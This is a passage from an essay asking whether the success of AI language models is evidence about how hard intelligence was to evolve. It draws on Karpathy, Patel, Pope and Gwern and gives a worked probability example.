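Progress in AI can also inform estimates of how hard intelligence was to evolve. If engineers can get close to human-level intelligence with fairly simple learning methods, perhaps intelligence was not the hard part of evolution either. Our existence did not depend on AI research succeeding, so the observation selection effect does not bias this evidence, just as it does not bias the evidence from echolocation.

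In October 2025, Patel asked Andrej Karpathy whether his work on AI had made him more or less surprised that intelligence evolved. Karpathy was still surprised. He could imagine a thousand planets like the Earth with bacteria on most of them, but would have expected evolution to get stuck on animals "doing animal-like things". The evidence made him less sure. Bacteria existed for about 2 billion years before complex cells, but humans appeared only a few hundred million years after the first animals, and ravens seem to have evolved intelligence separately.

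Patel suggested that the algorithm might be simple. He quoted Richard Sutton's view that an AI as intelligent as a squirrel would be most of the way to AGI, and argued that evolution reached this level almost as soon as there was enough oxygen, about 600 million years ago. But mammals appeared just over 200 million years ago, so evolution took several hundred million years to get from early animals to anything like a squirrel's brain.

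Two papers give some support to the view that AI's success is a kind of convergent evolution. *The Darwinian Mind of the Machine* argues that training a language model is better described as very fast evolution in an environment of pure text than as learning, and that the model's grasp of language is an example of convergence. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) compares the repeated evolution of eyes with the way different AI designs, trained on different kinds of data, seem to develop similar internal representations. If many designs produce similar results, workable designs are probably not very rare.

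But the environment in both cases contains what people have written, drawn and filmed. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) ties human achievement to the enormous communities of knowledge that language, particularly written language, made possible. AI systems start with the products of those communities. They may therefore have inherited the part that was hard to produce, just as crows and octopuses may have inherited the hard part of intelligence from the ancestor they share with us.

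In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope argues against predicting AI from evolution. He estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution, even if only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns survives. AI training, like culture, keeps what has been learned. If this difference from biological evolution makes evolution a bad guide to AI, then inferences from AI to evolution are unreliable too.

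Despite the text objection, the success of language models still counts against the claim that workable algorithms are rare, at least for algorithms that can absorb an existing culture. It is much weaker evidence that a smooth path led to them in nature, because engineers calculate which changes will help and can give a half-finished system all the data it needs, while an animal has to survive at every stage.

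Intelligence could also be rare for reasons unrelated to algorithms. Patel credited Shulman and the writer Gwern with the view that birds have the same kind of scalable algorithm as primates but could not fly with much larger brains. Humans had hands and a way of life that rewarded each small increase in intelligence. Gwern adds that such ways of life may be rare. A skill must be important enough to be worth learning, but if the environment is too stable, evolution will make the skill innate. AI developers can reward learning whenever they like, so their success does not show how often nature rewards it.

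*The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) similarly treats many ingredients of intelligence as generic, but leaves open whether the path that produced AI on Earth is typical. The worked example suggests that AI's progress can settle little. Suppose that progress is three times as likely if there was an easy route from the first nervous systems to intelligence, a modest ratio that allows for the help AI gets from human text. The probability that such a route existed then rises from 76% to about 90%, but the probability that intelligence is common on living planets rises only from 29% to 34%, because AI research cannot test whether the luck came before nervous systems.

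A better test would be to train AI systems without anything people have made and see whether they develop language and a growing stock of knowledge. Karpathy said in 2025 that language models had no culture of their own, and imagined them writing books for one another. If systems that had never seen human work began to do that, it would be evidence about how hard it is to develop language and culture, a step AI can now skip by training on human text.
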